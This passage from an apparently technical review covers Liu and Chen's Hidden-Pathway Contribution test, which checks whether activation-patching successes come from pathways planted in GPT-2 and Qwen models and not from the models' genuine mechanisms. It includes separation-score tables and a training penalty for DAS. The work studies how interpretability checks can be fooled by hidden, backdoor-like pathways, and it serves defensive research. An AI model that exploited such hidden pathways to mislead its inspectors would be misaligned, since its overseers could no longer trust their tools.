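Liu and Chen compared distances at the patched layer with tests of what happens afterwards. Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), works in three steps:

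1. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. They repeat the patched run and force every neuron to stay within its range.
3. They measure how much of the answer's lead over the alternative disappears, and divide this by the typical lead on natural prompts.

Suppose the patched answer leads by 4 points, but by only 1 point when the neurons stay in range, and the typical natural lead is 3 points. HPC is then $(4-1)/3 = 1$. A variant first moves the neurons' joint activity towards combinations found in similar natural runs.

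The table shows how well each measure separates wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A score of 0.50 is chance, and a score below 0.50 means the wrong-mechanism successes tend to look more normal than the genuine ones. Each range covers both tasks and all four models. In an "out-of-range" pathway, individual neurons take values they never have on natural prompts. In an "in-range" pathway, every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, as with the point $(r, r)$ outside the disc.

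| Measure | Out-of-range pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of the abnormal part on other natural states | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Abnormality of later MLP activity | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

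A patched state's distance from natural states, measured at the patched layer, is a poor guide to whether a successful patch is genuine. In many cases, patches that worked through a planted pathway were closer to natural states than genuine patches were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to trigger a pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Distance is more useful when failed patches are included. With those included, the nearest-state distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding patches in which a pathway supplied more than half of the answer's lead.

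The third measure in the table, from Grant and colleagues, isolates the part of a patched state that lies outside the natural distribution, adds it to other natural states and checks whether the output changes. It does better than most distance measures because it ignores harmless directions, but it was unreliable on in-range pathways.

HPC is the best of these measures for out-of-range pathways, but it has an advantage in that test because it checks for exactly the kind of activity these pathways produce. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check. No measure was reliable on in-range pathways, which are the harder test. On Qwen's pronoun task, even the better version of HPC scored 0.48. Results for a single setup can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setup on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and some scores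 changed by up to 0.21.

### Searches that find hidden pathways

On the pronoun task, when DAS was free to learn its directions in a model with out-of-range pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. DAS is trained only to produce the right answer, so it uses whichever route is easiest. An adapter trained to produce correct descriptions might also rely on out-of-range pathways for the same reason, although nobody has tested this with planted pathways.

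In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for abnormal MLP activity in the layers after the patch. On the same task and pathways, this cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on a planted pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when they barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

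The same test found few signs of hidden pathways in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions had an HPC above 1, and none from whole-state patches did. The exception was Qwen on the "is" or "are" task, where 49 of 154 successes had an HPC above 1 when DAS could not use the main direction of variation or the direction it would normally learn. These 49 are only candidates, because an unmodified model has no ground truth to check them against. The low rates elsewhere are also limited evidence against hidden pathways, because in the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used out-of-range pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones.

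Even the reassuring result for whole-state patches may not hold for patches between layers or models, because the vectors in that test were natural for the layer that received them. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the final token position. In a patched readout, information often reaches later words through attention to the placeholder, which HPC would miss.

A version of the test could still work for readouts with a few possible answers. In the purple broccoli example, one would record the range of each neuron's activation on ordinary prompts that say an object is purple, then keep activations within those ranges while the model reads the patched state. If "purple" were no longer the top answer, the original answer would depend on unusual activity. An open-ended description is harder to test because there is no obvious set of natural runs with the same output. A trained reader is even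 harder to test because learning to read inserted states may make its activity on them differ from its activity on ordinary text.
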